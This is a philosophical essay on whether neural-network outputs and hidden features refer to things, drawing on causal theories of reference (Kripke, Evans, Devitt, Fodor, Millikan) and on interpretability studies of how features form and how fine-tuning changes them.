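The first average has slope 4(*p* − *q*) with respect to *p*, and the second has slope (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Both slopes are negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when it is above, so both averages are lowest when *p* equals *q*. A network that can match the true proportion for every kind of record will end up with the same outputs whichever measure the engineers choose.

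The choice can matter only when the network does not match the true probabilities, perhaps because it has too few weights or too little data. For example, a very limited network might be able to settle into only two states. In the bold state, it assigns the true outcome a probability of 0.999 for nine borrowers and 0.001 for the tenth. In the cautious state, it assigns the true outcome a probability of 0.65 for all ten.

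| State | Total Brier score | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Cautious | 2.45 | 4.31 |

The Brier score favours the bold state and log loss favours the cautious one, but this doesn't show that the outputs are about different properties. The borrowers, the labels and the labellers' intentions are the same in both cases, so both networks have the same anchor on either the common-property or the intended-property view. The measure of error affects reference only if the anchor depends partly on how the finished network behaves, in which case reference doesn't depend on the training history alone.

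### Choosing a theory by what people learn from it

Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson to decide between versions of the account. As Kim explains in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet* (2024), Williamson held that the correct theory of reference maximises the knowledge of the people whose words it interprets. Cappelen and Dever argue that with an AI system, we care about what its users come to know, not what the system knows, so the correct theory maximises the interpreter's knowledge.

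The principle selects the interpretation on which "high risk" means that the applicant is likely to default, because a loan officer who reads the output then learns something useful, provided SmartCredit is reliable. If "high risk" meant that the applicant's account number is prime, the officer would end up with many false beliefs. If it meant that the applicant has filled in a form, the officer's belief would be true, but the officer would already have known it.

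The principle gives a less welcome result for the bank that marked everyone from two neighbourhoods. SmartCredit's output is now unreliable as a report of who is likely to default, and gives the officer no knowledge of that, but it is reliable as a report of where people live. If we apply the principle to this network alone, we have to interpret the output that resulted from the bank's mistake as true statements about addresses. Cappelen and Dever can avoid this by using the principle to choose a general theory for AI systems, because a theory that usually gives interpreters the most knowledge can still imply that a badly trained network is often wrong.

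The principle might be only a way of finding the right theory, in which case the facts about training determine the referent and our knowledge is evidence about which facts matter. Or it might be part of what makes a theory right, in which case reference depends on us. Cappelen and Dever lean towards the second reading when they discuss names. They take a name's referent to be the dominant source of the information associated with the name, and they hold that interpreters' interests help determine which source is dominant. On this reading, two groups with different interests could have reason to assign different referents to the same output.

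Kim's argument shows how far this dependence could go. Kim applies the principle to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and cites two studies from the same year. In one, GPT-4 often gave up a correct answer when a user challenged it with an absurd argument. In the other, it stated parts of a mathematical theory correctly but failed to apply them to simple questions. On Williamson's account, a belief is knowledge only if the person could not easily have gone wrong by forming a belief in a similar way. Users who don't know where GPT-4 is unreliable could easily have gone wrong. Kim concludes that they gain no knowledge from it, even when it is right, and that its outputs do not yet mean anything.

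The "yet" strangely implies that if researchers published a complete list of GPT-4's weaknesses, its outputs would acquire meaning even though nobody had changed its weights. Kim accepts something close to this and calls for more openness about how models perform. One could also take it as a reason to reject the principle, or at least Kim's use of it. Applied to general theories, the principle does not imply that each system must give its users knowledge before its outputs can mean anything.

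Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* that people can acquire knowledge from a language model's outputs even though those outputs mean nothing. A botanist learns a tree's age from its rings in a similar way. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, we can't conclude that an output has the content we assign to it just because that interpretation would give us knowledge.

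### Whose intention?

Many philosophers would say that Cappelen and Dever have abstracted away the speaker's intention to refer, which causal theories of reference cannot do without. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, observes that uses of the word "gold" are causally related to jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and undiscovered fake gold, as well as to the metal. Nothing in these relations themselves singles out the one that determines the referent. Following Putnam's later criticism of his own earlier work, Müller concludes that the speaker must want to refer to that particular metal with that word.

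Müller turns this into a dilemma for computers. If the symbols a computer manipulates already have meaning, someone must have built it in. If they don't, the computer would have to acquire meaning without using any desire, interest or other state that is already about something, which Müller argues is impossible.

The desires and intentions involved in SmartCredit's training are those of the people who built it. The labellers meant to mark risky borrowers, and the engineers wanted a network that would find more of them. On the intended-property view, these intentions distinguish high risk from everything else in the causal history. Wheeler also appeals to people's intentions in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "design intention". He denies that human chains of communication link a language model's names to their bearers, but holds that the model's outputs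 can still be true or false.

Müller could reply that this gives the outputs meaning only for us, as a pocket calculator's display has meaning only for the person who reads it. But a theory of reference for SmartCredit does not have to show that "high risk" means anything *to SmartCredit*, just as the blue line on a map can stand for a river without meaning anything to the map. Müller's point about the many causal relations is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any representation, whoever uses it. The labellers' intentions offer an answer in the case of the outputs.

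Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also question whether borrowed meaning is inferior. Their example is Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colours. Alex could think this only after learning the word "quark", so the content of the thought came from the language. They add that Alex's perceptual beliefs get their contents from evolution, which selected the perceptual systems for representing certain things. If Alex's content can come from outside, Cappelen and Dever see no reason to object when a language model's does too.

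The quark example may not persuade a follower of Müller, since Alex presumably intends to use the word as physicists do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the proposal that deference to other speakers could take the place of intentions for language models. Perception is the better example for Cappelen and Dever because evolution involves no intentions. The perception example also relies on a different idea, that a state's content depends on what the state was selected for, and that idea needs separate examination.

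### Could attention replace intention?

In *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, Raftopoulos and Müller (2002) proposed that attention fixes the referent of a person's perceptual "that" without any description or concept. Attention can single out an object before the person recognises what it is.

Raftopoulos and Müller relied on experiments in which people watch identical shapes moving around a screen. A cue marks some of the shapes at the start, and people can then keep track of those shapes among the others. Since all the shapes look the same, people must be following each one's path through space and time. Psychologists say that the visual system opens an "object-file" for each shape. The file first records only that there is a distinct, persisting thing, and features such as colour may enter it later. Raftopoulos and Müller separate this *individuation* of an object from its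 *identification* as a house or a cat. They argue that moving the eyes to an object works rather like pointing, and that it provides the causal link with which Kripke's baptism of a star begins.

If this is right, at least one kind of reference does not need a prior intention to refer to something under a description. It is less clear that a computer could refer in this way. By 2009 Müller counted attention and object-files among the processes that already involve meaning and so are unavailable to a purely formal system, whereas the earlier paper presents them as automatic and free of concepts. Whether these processes can explain how reference begins depends on which account is correct.

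SmartCredit faces a more practical obstacle, because it receives columns of figures and has no borrower in front of it to follow. Language models do have a mechanism called attention, but it calculates how much each part of the input should affect the processing of another part and does not track an object in the world. A network that follows cars through a video would be a closer match, although its attention would at best fix on a particular car. The qua problem would remain, because labels such as "water" and "dog" concern kinds. For kinds, individuation is only a first step, as Raftopoulos and Müller said of their own solution.

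### Features that nobody labelled

The discussion so far concerns outputs that engineers compared with labels. A hidden feature has no label until a researcher attaches one after training. A researcher who points at a direction in activation space and calls it "the water feature" performs a sort of baptism, but what they name is the feature, not water. This settles what the researcher's phrase refers to, but it doesn't make the feature itself refer to water.

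In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever make a related complaint about interpretability research. They describe researchers who compute the image that activates a neuron most strongly, see a dog's snout in it and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by detecting snouts. They object that the image is only an arrangement of pixels, which we call a snout. It could be an image of a snout because it resembles one, because its maker intended it as one, or because snouts reliably cause it. We can't learn from interpretability tools alone which of these relations, if any, gives the neuron its content. Cappelen and Dever add that if a pattern of brain cells in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, nobody would conclude that you were thinking about Argentina.

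Could training anchor the snout neuron as it anchors the outputs? In the usual method, backpropagation, the algorithm compares the network's output with the label and works backwards to find how each neuron contributed to the error. Take a simple network that gives the probability *p* that a picture shows a dog, and suppose that the snout neuron raises the output through a connection of weight 2. With log loss and the standard formula for turning a total into a probability, the error changes with the neuron's activation at the rate

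2 × (*p* − *y*)

Suppose the network is then shown a dog from behind. No snout is visible, the neuron is only weakly active, and *p* is 0.6. The correct label is "dog", so *y* is 1 and the rate is −0.8. More activity in the snout neuron would reduce the error, so training adjusts the neuron to be *more* active on a picture without a snout. Over many pictures the neuron may still end up responding mainly to snouts, since they help to distinguish dogs from other things, but the only label ever used to correct it was "dog".

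If we applied the anchoring account directly to hidden neurons, the snout neuron would refer to dogs. So would neurons for fur, ears and tails, as long as training used them to predict the same label. This is a poor result for a theory that is supposed to explain how features differ in content. A better version would have to consider what each neuron contributed to the network's success, not just the label.

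Another of Cappelen and Dever's examples comes closer to what is needed. They imagine a speaker who produces sentences by shortcuts, such as recalling an old sentence and swapping some of the words. A separate grammar module in the speaker's brain occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever hold that the module's rules determine which sentences are well formed, even though a scan of the brain during speech would find only the shortcuts. They then replace the module with something outside the head, such as a linguist or a whole community. On this view, whatever trains an internal process can set the standard by which it succeeds or fails. But their example is about following rules, and the module corrects whole sentences, so it does not show how each shortcut could get a referent of its own.

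The gap is wider for large language models. Most of their training is self-supervised, which means that the targets come from the data without anyone labelling them. The model takes part of a text and assigns probabilities to the next word, and the algorithm compares these with the actual next word. After "the clouds broke and down came the", the target might be "rain", but it is never a label marking the passage as about water. If comparison with a target anchors an output, the model's predictions are anchored first to words. A sparse autoencoder adds a second round of training, but its target is the model's own activation vector, so that round provides no label for water either.

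We also can't rely on the intentions that helped with SmartCredit, because engineers intend a language model to predict text and be useful, and usually have no particular hidden feature in mind. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes meaning that comes from a producer's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language the producer uses, and argues that the outputs of language models have only the second kind. A direction in activation space is not a word of English, as a printed "water" is, so it cannot get its meaning simply by belonging to the language.

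The interpreter's-knowledge principle might still apply, with interpretability researchers as the interpreters. On the stronger reading, however, a feature that affected a model's answers for two years before anyone examined it would have had no referent during that time, unless possible interpreters also count. And what researchers could learn may not support the label they have chosen. In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever allow that an AI system may sort things into categories for which we have no words. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and much else to find out why people in a town are dying younger, and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. These may form a real pattern that no existing word describes. Their example concerns a system's output, but a hidden feature is at least as likely to have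 no word for it, because nobody chose a human category for it to match.

Engineers could remove the difficulty for one neuron by choosing it in advance and training it directly against labels for water. The neuron would then have its own samples and corrections, and the labellers would have had water in mind. Anchoring would apply to it as it does to SmartCredit's outputs, and it would be just as unsettled whether the neuron refers to the property its samples share or the one the labellers intended. The features that researchers find with sparse autoencoders do not have this kind of history.

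## Can many training examples fix a referent as repeated encounters do for a name?

In Kripke's picture, a single event, the baptism, ties a name to its bearer. Training has no such event, because a feature forms over thousands of small changes to the weights, each in response to many examples. But names may also depend less on a single event than Kripke suggested, as Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt both thought. The processes they described look more like training than a baptism does.

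### How "Madagascar" changed its bearer

In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), Evans argued that a name can acquire a new bearer even though every speaker means to keep the old one. His example was "Madagascar", which once named a part of the African mainland. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, tells the story in a slightly simplified form:

1. Marco Polo hears the name from sailors and intends to use it for the place they mean. He comes to believe, wrongly, that the place is an island, and his *Travels* spread the mistake.
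2. For the next few centuries, European mapmakers who rely on Polo draw a large island off the coast of East Africa and write "Madagascar" beside it.
3. Around 1500 the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias strays off course and sights a large island where his map shows one. He and his crew call it "Madagascar".
4. Other people adopt this use, and today the name refers to the island.

(Dias in fact called the island Saint Lawrence at first, and John Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), dates the decisive change to the sixteenth century.) Each speaker in the story intends to keep the reference, as Kripke requires, and the chain leads back to the mainland. Kripke's picture therefore implies that people who say "Madagascar" today are talking about the mainland, which is plainly false.

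Evans concluded that Kripke had put the causal link in the wrong place. The University of Washington course notes *Evans* explain that Kripke's link runs from the naming of a thing to later uses of the name, while Evans's runs from the thing itself to the information that speakers associate with the name. For Evans, the name refers to the dominant source of that information, even when the information is true of something else. Most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island, so the name refers to the island. If Schmidt found the incompleteness proof, "found the proof" is true of Schmidt, but people believe it of Gödel because of what Gödel did, so "Gödel" still refers to Gödel.

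Evans imagined a case in which either of two people could be the dominant source of the beliefs attached to a name. A youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the old villagers mistake him for Turnip. Younger villagers learn the name from them, and eventually the old villagers die. If they passed on almost nothing about the youth, the hermit is now the dominant source of what the remaining villagers believe, and "Turnip" has become his name. If they passed on many stories about the youth, the name still refers to him, and villagers who learned the facts would admit that the hermit isn't Turnip.

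Cappelen and Dever apply the idea to an AI system that reports on "the economy". Its data cover the whole United States, but over time its calculations come to depend mainly on the figures from California. As with names, Cappelen and Dever hold that people's interests determine whether the dominant source is California or the whole country, which still supplies most of the data.

Their example is about a system's output, and Evans's examples are about names that people attach beliefs to. A hidden feature has no beliefs attached to it. Its nearest equivalent to a body of information is the set of weights that determine when it is active, which training examples have changed. If Evans's account carries over, a feature refers to the dominant source of those changes. We would then need a way to measure how much each source contributed.

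### Many groundings

Devitt keeps Kripke's causal chain but gives it many starting points. *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt, 2025) describes a grounding as a causal link between a speaker and an object that is the focus of the speaker's perception. A baptism usually provides the first grounding, and every later use of the name in direct response to its bearer provides another. A typical name therefore rests on a network of causal chains.

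When the pattern of groundings changes, the reference changes too. On Devitt's view, as Michaelson explains it, two thoughts lie behind Dias's first cry of "Madagascar", one linked to the mainland through the name's history and the other to the island in front of him. At this stage Dias is simply misusing the name. As more sailors do the same, the old reference becomes less secure, and after an indeterminate period the name comes to refer to the island.

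During that period the name refers partially to both places. Hartry Field, who introduced the idea of partial reference, proposed that a statement is true if it is true for every candidate referent and false if it is false for every candidate. "Madagascar is near the equator" might then be true and "Madagascar is an island" neither true nor false.

Devitt's account suits networks better than Kripke's in one respect, because it drops Kripke's requirement that someone who learns a name intend to keep its reference. He argues that learning a name is a largely unconscious process that requires no thoughts about the name. But a grounding still needs a perceiver who focuses on one object. When a network in training receives a picture of a glass of water on a table, nothing comparable to a perceiver's focus selects the water.

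Having many examples helps with this, because pictures of lakes and rain include neither the glass nor the table. But any property that all the examples share is still a candidate for the referent, as with SmartCredit's borrowers.

### Counting examples and weighing them

Michaelson objects that Devitt's account amounts to a voting scheme, and that nobody has said how much each vote should count. If recent encounters count heavily, names change bearers too easily. If they count for little, Dias's crew could live on the island for months and still be saying false things about the mainland. In a neural network, researchers can calculate the effect of each example.

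Consider a network that estimates the probability *p* that a picture shows water. It computes a score *z* and converts it with the standard formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For a picture with the label "water", the log loss is −ln *p*. Its slope with respect to *p* is −1/*p*, and the slope of *p* with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying the two gives

slope of the loss with respect to *z* = −(1 − *p*)

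Raising the score therefore reduces the loss at the rate 1 − *p*, which we can call the example's push. The push is close to zero for a picture that the network already classifies with confidence and large for a surprising one.

Suppose that 1,000 pictures have the label "water". Of these, 970 do show water, and the network gives them a probability of 0.99. The other 30 show glasses of alcohol that someone mislabelled, and the network gives these 0.5.

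| Pictures | Number | Push of each | Total push | Share of pictures | Share of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 970 | 0.01 | 9.7 | 97% | 39% |
| Alcohol | 30 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 3% | 61% |

Water is overwhelmingly the dominant source if we count encounters, with the alcohol pictures as a few mistakes, but alcohol is dominant if we weigh each encounter by how much it changed the network.

But weighing examples by their push at a single moment can't be right. Near the start of training, when the network gave every picture a probability of about 0.5, the water pictures had a total push of 485 and the alcohol pictures had 15, the same as now. The water pictures have lost influence only because the network has learned to recognise water. A person's thousandth encounter with water grounds the word "water" as well as the first did, and it would be strange if learning to recognise water made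 the network's output stop referring to it.

Counting examples has the opposite fault, because it gives equal weight to a picture that the network already classifies perfectly. Such a picture changes nothing in the network, so a causal theorist has little reason to count it as much as the others. A better measure would be the difference each group of examples made over the whole of training, though finding it means tracing a feature back to its training data.

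The calculation concerns an output that has its own label. For a hidden feature, the effect of an example also depends on how the feature contributes to the output. In a language model the targets are words, and the formula is similar. Training raises the score of the actual next word with a push of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word, and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its probability. If a feature helps to predict "rain", "river" and "wet", the pushes on all three words change it. So an example can ground a hidden feature only indirectly, through the feature's effect on the model's predictions, whereas a sailor who sees the island grounds the name "Madagascar" directly.

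### Encounters that arrive in batches

Training also differs from a series of encounters in that engineers usually feed examples to a network in batches, and the algorithm makes a single change in response to the whole batch. If a batch contains examples of both water and alcohol, no separate event ties the feature to either.

The same change can also alter every feature in the network. Pointing at a river and saying "water" doesn't change what "gold" refers to, but training on a batch of legal documents may slightly change when the water feature is active. Those documents are part of the feature's causal history, even though they aren't encounters with water. An account of how features are grounded has to exclude them, perhaps by considering only the examples that made the feature more active on similar inputs.

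Order and repetition also matter. The alcohol pictures would make up a much smaller share of the push if they all arrived at the start. Showing the network one photograph of a pond a hundred times changes the weights a hundred times but provides only one causal contact with a pond, whereas Devitt's sailors make fresh contact with the island each time they see it. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides some evidence that chance has a limited effect on training. It compares fifty training runs of language models that differ in size and in the random seed, which controls such things as the starting weights. Apart from a few outliers, the models went through similar phases of learning at similar times. But it compares whole models, so individual features could still have different histories in different runs.

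The two cases also differ because a name already exists when someone uses it in a second encounter, whereas most features don't exist at the start of training, when the weights are random. The early examples help create the feature that later examples are supposed to ground again.

### When features form

Researchers have begun to observe this process. Much of their work uses Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 versions of each model, called checkpoints, over 143,000 training steps. Checkpoints are hard to compare because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two checkpoints may organise their activations differently, so a feature in one cannot automatically be matched to a feature in the other.

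Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, dealt with this by training a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that receives activations from many checkpoints at once. It gives each feature one coefficient per input but a separate vector for every checkpoint. At checkpoints where the feature doesn't exist, its vector shrinks almost to zero, so the vector's length shows when the feature is present. They applied the method to 32 checkpoints of two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights.

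Most features began to form around step 1,000, and most of those lasted through more than 60% of the checkpoints. Features that depend only on the previous word appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on a wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 features, complexity correlated modestly (0.31) with the time at which a feature peaked.

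Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two smaller Pythia models. They counted features at neighbouring checkpoints as the same if their activity on 20,000 positions in a text had a correlation of at least 0.5. They found about 50 lasting features in each model. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of these already existed in one model and 59% in the other. This early appearance follows partly from the definition, since a lasting feature had to be stable at four of the six later checkpoints and so had to exist by step 40,000.

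About a third of the lasting features were weakly active at step 0, before any example had changed a weight, so their initial activity can't come from causal contact with the world. If they later refer to something, training must have turned an existing pattern into a representation, much as parents can give a baby a name whose sound already existed. Ge and colleagues also found features in the random starting weights, but those tended to fade.

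In the smaller model, 43% of the features that were active across the widest range of text at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of those active across the narrowest range. Stecher and colleagues suggest that broadly active features receive more corrections. Such features resemble a name that people often use in front of its bearer, but the corrections would explain why a feature lasts, not what it refers to.

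It is also unclear how far these results apply to a feature with a label like "water". Many of the lasting features respond to things like damaged characters, legal boilerplate or sentence openers such as "However". In the smaller model, disabling the 32 features with the clearest labels raised the prediction error by only 0.001 nats (the unit of log loss), while disabling the 19 with unclear labels raised it by 0.91, with a wide margin of error.

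A feature's direction can change a great deal during training. Ge and colleagues found that most directions before step 1,000 were almost at right angles to those afterwards. In Stecher and colleagues' models, the pattern of activity had largely settled by step 1,000, but the directions took most of the remaining training to settle. A change of direction doesn't necessarily break a feature's history. Michaelson says similarly that a name keeps its bearer through changes of spelling and pronunciation as long as the chain of use is unbroken.

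A crosscoder could not detect a feature that changed its referent as "Madagascar" did, because it gives a feature the same coefficients at every checkpoint. If a feature gradually moved from water to alcohol, the crosscoder would show a water feature fading and an alcohol feature emerging. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared a Pythia model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. Features for single tokens gave way to features for whole grammatical categories, even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. The new features may have replaced the old ones, or the old ones may have broadened. Stecher and colleagues' matching could follow a gradual change, since it only requires features to be similar at neighbouring checkpoints, but the lasting features they found changed little after step 1,000.

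Features from an autoencoder also have a second history, the autoencoder's own training. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that each unit receives its role in an early event in that training, and that the outcome predicts how interpretable the unit will be 19,000 steps later. The observed "birth" of a feature may therefore reflect the autoencoder as well as the network.

### Fine-tuning as a new round of groundings

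Engineers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If training examples are like groundings, fine-tuning resembles Dias's arrival at the island. It exposes an existing feature to a new pattern of examples, and the feature's reference could stay the same, become partial or change altogether.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's features. The model was Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, and Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy for each of four tasks. Chopra then compared each copy with the original on the same texts. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. These are the results for a late layer, with an autoencoder of about 262,000 features:

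| Task | Training examples | Similarity of raw activations | Similarity of feature coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Using software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Raw activations with a similarity of 0.960 still differ by an angle of about 16 degrees, even though they seem to have barely moved. A feature's coefficient is zero below a threshold, so a modest change in the activations can switch many features on or off. Chopra also found changes in features unrelated to the task, as we would expect if each update can affect every feature.

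Chopra kept the original model's autoencoder throughout. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that in a simple linear autoencoder, rotating all the feature directions together changes the coefficients but leaves every reconstruction exactly the same. A new autoencoder trained after fine-tuning might therefore find different features even in a network that had not changed. Chopra's fixed autoencoder avoids this problem, but it may describe the fine-tuned model badly. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning turns the directions of features while preserving what they respond to. Chopra's figures can't test this, because a fixed autoencoder would give different coefficients whether or not the features still responded to the same things. The figures also don't show whether any feature changed its referent.

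If every example counts equally, 2,000 new examples could hardly ever outweigh a model's original training. But they could do so at once if examples are weighted by how much they change the model, because the model predicts the new ones poorly and has stopped learning from the old ones.

Michaelson would settle the referent without a vote. On the view that Michaelson calls Futurism, what happens after someone uses a name can help determine what it referred to. Dias's first use was an unintentional baptism if it was the first significant step towards a practice of using the name for the island, and a mistake otherwise. This is harder to apply to a network, because engineers can copy a checkpoint and fine-tune the copies in different ways. If the water feature comes to respond to all clear liquids in one copy and only to seawater in another, the original checkpoint has two futures. Michaelson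 allows that one use of a name can belong to two practices and have a referent relative to each. A Futurist could say the same about the feature, but then the original feature would have no single referent.

### The drifting cancer detector

Cappelen and Dever describe a program that keeps changing after its formal training ends. Engineers train it to detect cancer from labelled cases, and then allow it to look for patterns in new cases and adjust its own categories. Eventually it disagrees with many of the original labels. Cappelen and Dever consider what doctors might discover:

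- **It has improved.** Some of the original labels were wrong, and the program now detects cancer better than the people who trained it.
- **It has found a better category.** "Cancer" turns out to be a confused category that groups unlike conditions together, and the program has moved to one that makes more medical sense.
- **It has gone astray.** The program now responds to some arbitrary collection of facts about blood chemistry.

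If the program has improved, its output is presumably still about cancer, and the wrong labels were like the lumps of pyrite in Kripke's pile of gold. The idea of partial reference fits the program with the better category. Its verdict on a patient is true if the patient's condition belongs to both the old and new categories, false if it belongs to neither, and neither true nor false if it belongs to only one.

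The program that has gone astray is a problem for both Evans and Devitt. After enough new cases, blood chemistry could become the dominant source of its categories, and the pattern of encounters would have shifted too. Its verdicts would then be true reports about blood chemistry, so any malfunction could become correct by lasting long enough. One remedy is to count only encounters in which something could have corrected the program. The labelled cases would then be the only groundings, and the program would be wrong about cancer. But the program with the better category would also be wrong wherever that category differs from cancer.

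Cappelen and Dever think that many such questions have no answer in advance, and that the answers will depend on how people decide to interpret these systems, perhaps over a century. This is plausible for the detector's output, because doctors rely on it to treat cancer patients and so have a reason to call its stray results errors. Nobody relies on a hidden feature in that way. Ordinary fine-tuning also continues to correct the network. If it makes a water feature respond to alcohol, the new examples have shaped the feature by the same process as the old ones. A causal theorist who treats the old examples as the standard and the new ones as a source of error needs a reason other than how many examples there were or how strongly they changed the feature.

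## Which item in the causal chain does a feature refer to?

Suppose we knew which training examples shaped the water feature, and they were all photographs of real water. The feature's history would still contain many things it could refer to. When the feature activates on a photograph of a lake, the causes include the pixel values the network received, the photograph itself, a wet-looking surface, and the liquid in the lake, which is H2O. Saying that the feature refers to its cause does not determine which of these it refers to.

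### How far back, and as what?

The pixels, the photograph and the lake are different things at different distances from the feature, and the distance problem is how to choose which of them it refers to. The liquid in the lake is a single thing, but it belongs to many kinds, including liquids, samples of H2O and things with a wet-looking surface. Choosing among these kinds is called the qua problem, after the Latin for "as".

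Whether an activation is an error depends on which candidate the feature refers to. In the table below, an activation is correct if that candidate was in the input or in front of the camera.

| Candidate referent | Active on pure alcohol in a glass | Active on a dry varnished table | Active on a computer-generated lake | Inactive on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pixel patterns that activate it | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
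| Photographs of liquid water | Error | Error | Error | Correct |
| Surfaces that look wet | Correct | Correct | Error | Correct |
| Liquids | Correct | Error | Error | Correct |
| H2O | Error | Error | Error | Error |

With text, the causal chain also includes a writer's use of the word "water", which raises the separate question of whether a feature can refer to something through human words.

### Why causes alone leave no room for error

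On the simplest causal theory, a feature refers to whatever activates it. If alcohol sometimes activates the water feature, then the feature refers to water or alcohol. Any other apparent mistake expands the referent in the same way, so no activation ever counts as a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Measuring information doesn't help. Suppose the feature is active on 500 of 1,000 pictures, of which 490 show water and 10 show alcohol, and that none of the other 500 shows water. The feature carries about 0.93 bits about whether a picture shows water, and a full bit about whether it shows water or alcohol. The general reason is that

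information = *H*(activity) − *H*(activity, given the candidate)

where *H* measures uncertainty. The last term can't fall below zero, and it is zero when the candidate is the complete list of things that activate the feature. If we always choose the most informative candidate, no other candidate can beat the disjunction.

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske tried to allow for error by treating learning as a special period. While a child learns a concept, a teacher corrects the child until the relevant inner state carries the right information. The state then keeps that content, so anything else that activates it later causes an error. This would suit neural networks, since their training usually has a definite end. But Jerry Fodor objected that alcohol would have activated the child's water state during the learning period too, if anyone had shown the child some. The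 state therefore carried only the information "water or alcohol". One could reply that the teacher would then have corrected the child, but this reply makes the content depend on corrections that never took place.

Fodor's own answer was that errors depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. On a dark night a horse may cause someone to think "cow", but only because cows cause the same thought. If cows stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but someone who learned to look more carefully could stop mistaking horses for cows and still recognise cows. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On his account, the water feature would refer to water if alcohol activates it only because water does.

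We could try to test this in a network by breaking one connection and checking the other, but the result would depend on how we broke it. Retraining the network to ignore clear liquids in glasses would also stop it responding to glasses of water, but training it to read the labels on bottles might leave its response to water intact. Fodor also meant the dependence to hold between present causal laws, not between earlier and later events. The fact that the feature responds to alcohol now because the network was once trained on water would not be enough, so his theory gives less weight to history than Kripke's picture does.

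A further problem for Fodor is that water activates the feature only through pixels. If water came to look different, the old pixel patterns would still activate the feature, but if those patterns stopped activating it, water would no longer activate it either. On Fodor's theory, this asymmetry seems to mean that the feature refers to the pixel patterns rather than to water. Fodor replied that people can recognise a cow in indefinitely many ways, including by a moo or a newspaper report, so no particular pattern of stimulation is the one on which the rest depends. This reply is weaker for a network with fixed weights and a fixed input size, because the number of inputs that activate the feature is finite, though enormous.

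### What the feature is for

A heart that stops pumping blood has failed, even though it still obeys the laws of physics. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and on a widely held view this makes pumping their function. If a feature similarly had the function of tracking water, it could fail by activating on alcohol.

Dretske took this approach in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he argued that a state acquires the function of indicating water if learning gives it control over some behaviour *because* it indicates water. His best-known example, however, shows that this approach leaves open which item in the causal chain a state represents. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water, where the oxygen would kill them.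 Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. The bacterium's magnet has then misrepresented something if it represents the direction of oxygen-poor water, but it is working perfectly if it represents the direction of the local magnetic field.

Dretske thought that creatures able to learn new cues avoid this indeterminacy. If an animal can learn to recognise water by sight, sound or smell, water is the only thing common to every occasion when the state is active. A feature that responds to photographs of lakes and to French sentences about rivers partly meets this condition, but it gains no new cues after training stops.

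Ruth Millikan held that a state's content depends on the mechanisms that use it, which she called its consumers. The bacterium's swimming mechanism helped its ancestors survive only when there was oxygen-poor water in the direction of travel, so the magnet represents oxygen-poor water in that direction. A feature's consumers are the later layers of the network. The feature's content would be whatever had to be true for those layers' use of it to reduce training error.

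Millikan's view can place the referent too far away. Paul Pietroski imagined animals that climb a hill every morning because they enjoy the red light at the top, and so escape predators in the valley. On Millikan's view, their inner response to red represents the absence of predators, though none of them could recognise a predator. For a feature in an image classifier, the condition for success could similarly be that the picture shows water, or that the person who labelled the picture would call it water.

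Karen Neander looked instead at the mechanisms that produce a state. Toads snap at a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, as a worm does, but ignore the same strip when it moves upright. Neander concluded that the toad's visual state represents something small and elongated that moves lengthwise, not food, so a toad that snaps at cardboard sees it correctly even though it can't eat it. Her answer to the distance problem was that the visual system responds to patterns on the retina as a means of responding to things in front of the toad, not the reverse, so the state represents those things. By the same reasoning, the water feature would represent surfaces with a certain look, and its activity on alcohol would be correct. Neander restricted the theory to sensory states, so it doesn't imply that a thought about water is merely about how something looks.

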